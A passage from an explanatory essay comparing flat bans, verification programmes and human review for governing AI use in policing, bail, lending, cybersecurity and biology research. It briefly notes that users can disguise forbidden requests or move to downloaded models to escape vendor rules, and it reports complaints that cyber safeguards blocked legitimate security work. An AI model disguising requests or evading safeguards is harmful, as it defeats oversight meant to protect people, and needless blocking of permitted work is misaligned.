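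When OpenAI reviews a government or national security partnership, it considers the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments to comply. Under its principles, a partner's eligibility is only the start of the review, and government oversight officials should have enough access to supervise high-risk uses. OpenAI published the principles in July 2026 after a process that David Kris, an outside national security expert, helped run, according to the company's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026).

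A provider can't tell from approval alone what a customer does afterwards. In *Our agreement with the Department of War*, OpenAI makes a related criticism of other AI companies, which it says rely mainly on usage policies in national security work. It prefers to combine contract terms with cloud hosting, control over its own safety systems, and oversight by OpenAI staff who hold security clearances. A small sheriff's office is unlikely to get that much attention. The United States has roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies, and spending one working day reviewing each would occupy about 80 people for a year.

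A company that decides whether a use is safe enough also has a conflict of interest, because it earns money when it approves the use. OpenAI writes in its principles that it isn't the right institution to oversee government use of AI. In August 2026 it announced an initiative, described in *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security*, to give public oversight bodies training and tools for that job. Until those bodies can do the job, OpenAI's private decision may be the only advance check on a police department's use.

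### What the cyber and biology programmes show

The most developed approval schemes cover computer security and the life sciences, where the same knowledge helps both defenders and attackers. Anthropic's ordinary models block most cybersecurity work, according to the company's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Since October 2026, verified users have been able to apply for three levels of wider access, which Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes.

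| Level | Work it unlocks | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests and writing attack code | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

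Individuals prove their identity with an official photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. Companies supply their registration details, and those that want Red Team Access also need evidence of expertise, such as a testing accreditation or staff with recognised certificates. Anthropic reviews every Specialized Access application with the US government. Running a power station isn't enough to qualify for it, because most operators need only the defensive level. Denial-of-service attacks, extortion and physical damage are forbidden at every level.

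Members must generally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse, though some organisations are exempt. Security firms also need separate approval before using the programme for their clients. These rules go further than the credit conditions, under which the vendor doesn't learn who the reviewer is or whether the review took place.

OpenAI runs similar schemes. In April 2026, it limited a specialised model, GPT-5.4-Cyber, to verified defenders, according to AppSec Santa (2026). By July, it had agreed access for government partners in eight countries and for EU institutions. In biology, applicants must prove their identity and affiliation and show a research purpose that fits their institution's mission, according to OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research*. A separate programme gives selected institutions a less restricted version of OpenAI's services after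 checks on matters such as biosafety. Anthropic's usage policy also mentions a Life Sciences Verification Program with its own entry criteria.

Neither company seems to have published how many people or organisations take part in these verification programmes. The nearest figure comes from Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), which reports that about 200 groups had access to Mythos in June 2026 under Anthropic's separate arrangement for the most critical software. Rejection rates aren't public either, so outsiders can't tell whether the programmes turn away many legitimate users.

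The complaints that are easy to find come from people whom the safeguards blocked or who couldn't apply, not from applicants the companies rejected. Van de Meer (2026), in *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program*, describes a session in which Claude Opus 5.5 stopped partway through an answer and a weaker model took over. The filter also examines files and search results, so content the user never typed can trigger it. Van de Meer applied and got access, apparently on the same day. In a forum thread titled *Anthropic Cybersecurity Verification Program*, a user of the programming tool Cursor was told that only Cursor's enterprise teams could join through the tool. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

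Conditions like these can also push users toward less governed tools. A two-person testing firm that opened six months ago can't meet Anthropic's standard for small firms applying for Red Team Access unless it has other proof, such as an accreditation or credit for a recently discovered flaw. Without that proof, it could wait or download an open-weight model such as Kimi K3.1 Pro, which still does well on hacking tests despite its developer's precautions. Anthropic reduces the pressure to switch by giving applicants any lower access level they qualify for while it reviews the rest of their request, and by letting rejected applicants reapply after seven days.

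Approval schemes suit cybersecurity unusually well because vendors can recognise the restricted work from the request itself. They can block requests for attack code by default and allow them for users they have checked. A loan assessment, however, looks the same whether or not a qualified person will read it. A verification programme could confirm that a lender is licensed and has trained staff, but not that the staff read the assessments carefully.

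### The case for keeping some bans

A flat ban is easier to understand than most conditions. A police analyst who reads that Claude may not suggest whom to arrest doesn't have to work out what counts as meaningful review. A ban is also easier to enforce on a closed model. The vendor can find breaches by scanning traffic, because any request for an arrest recommendation breaks the rule. To check a review requirement, the vendor would have to observe how the customer's staff review the model's output.

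A department can satisfy conditions on paper by naming a qualified reviewer and keeping a signed form for every case, and still accept every recommendation. For this reason, Green thinks agencies shouldn't use an algorithm that violates fundamental rights or isn't trustworthy, even with human oversight. Green applies the same reasoning to the Wisconsin court that allowed the COMPAS risk score at sentencing, arguing that there was little evidence that judges' discretion made it safe to rely on a score that would be unsafe without it.

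Bans also have unclear boundaries. The analyst is barred from asking Claude whom to arrest but allowed to ask it for legal research, and a summary of the evidence against five suspects falls somewhere in between. Users can also disguise a forbidden request, and bans lose their advantage in enforcement once someone downloads a model. Because a ban applies equally to careful and careless users, careful users gain nothing from building safeguards.

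A ban may also block a tool that is better than what replaces it. Green cites evidence that algorithms can make some predictions more accurately and consistently than public servants. This argument is weaker for bail. In Dane County, risk scores made no measurable difference to the judge's decisions, so a ban there would have done little harm. But that trial tested a conventional scoring tool, and today's language models might do better or worse.

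Green proposes reviewing high-stakes government algorithms individually instead of banning algorithms in general. Before using one, an agency would have to justify it in writing, with evidence that any human oversight works, and win approval in a public review. This resembles OpenAI's approval process, except that a democratic body decides and the reasons are public. It would also deal with displacement better than any vendor's rule can, because a police force that left OpenAI for a downloaded model would still need the same approval, although it could use the model in secret.

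### Which rule fits which use

A flat ban makes most sense where mistakes are grave, no known safeguard catches them reliably, and people lose little if the use stops. Predicting from a profile alone that someone will commit a crime is a clear example. The ban is stronger if the law forbids the use with any tool, as EU law does here, because users can't escape it by changing vendors.

Prior approval is better for work that can do great good or great harm depending on who does it, if the vendor can recognise the work in its traffic and the number of customers is manageable. Testing a power grid's defences is a good example. Independent limits are best when a simple device can measure the danger, as with pressure, speed or a chemical dose, but a person must still handle cases where a permitted setting is wrong.

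Human review suits decisions that can wait for a person who has relevant information that the model lacks. It is most useful when the organisation later learns whether the decisions were right, because it can then measure how well its reviewers do. Loan refusals can wait for such a person, but the lender gets only part of this feedback because it never finds out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Planting errors for reviewers to catch would help to measure their performance. Reviewers can skip a kind of outcome that is clearly harmless to the person affected and easy to reverse. Disclosure is worth adding wherever people can contest a decision, but New York's experience suggests that it does little by itself.

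It is harder to tell whether a ban or conditional permission would work better for bail decisions. The case for a ban is that a wrong recommendation can keep someone in jail for weeks, judges have often done harm by overriding recommendations, and the measured benefit of risk scores is small. But a court can download a model in an afternoon, and few outside rules would then govern its use. If many courts did so, defendants might be safer with an approved tool that kept records and that their lawyers could examine.
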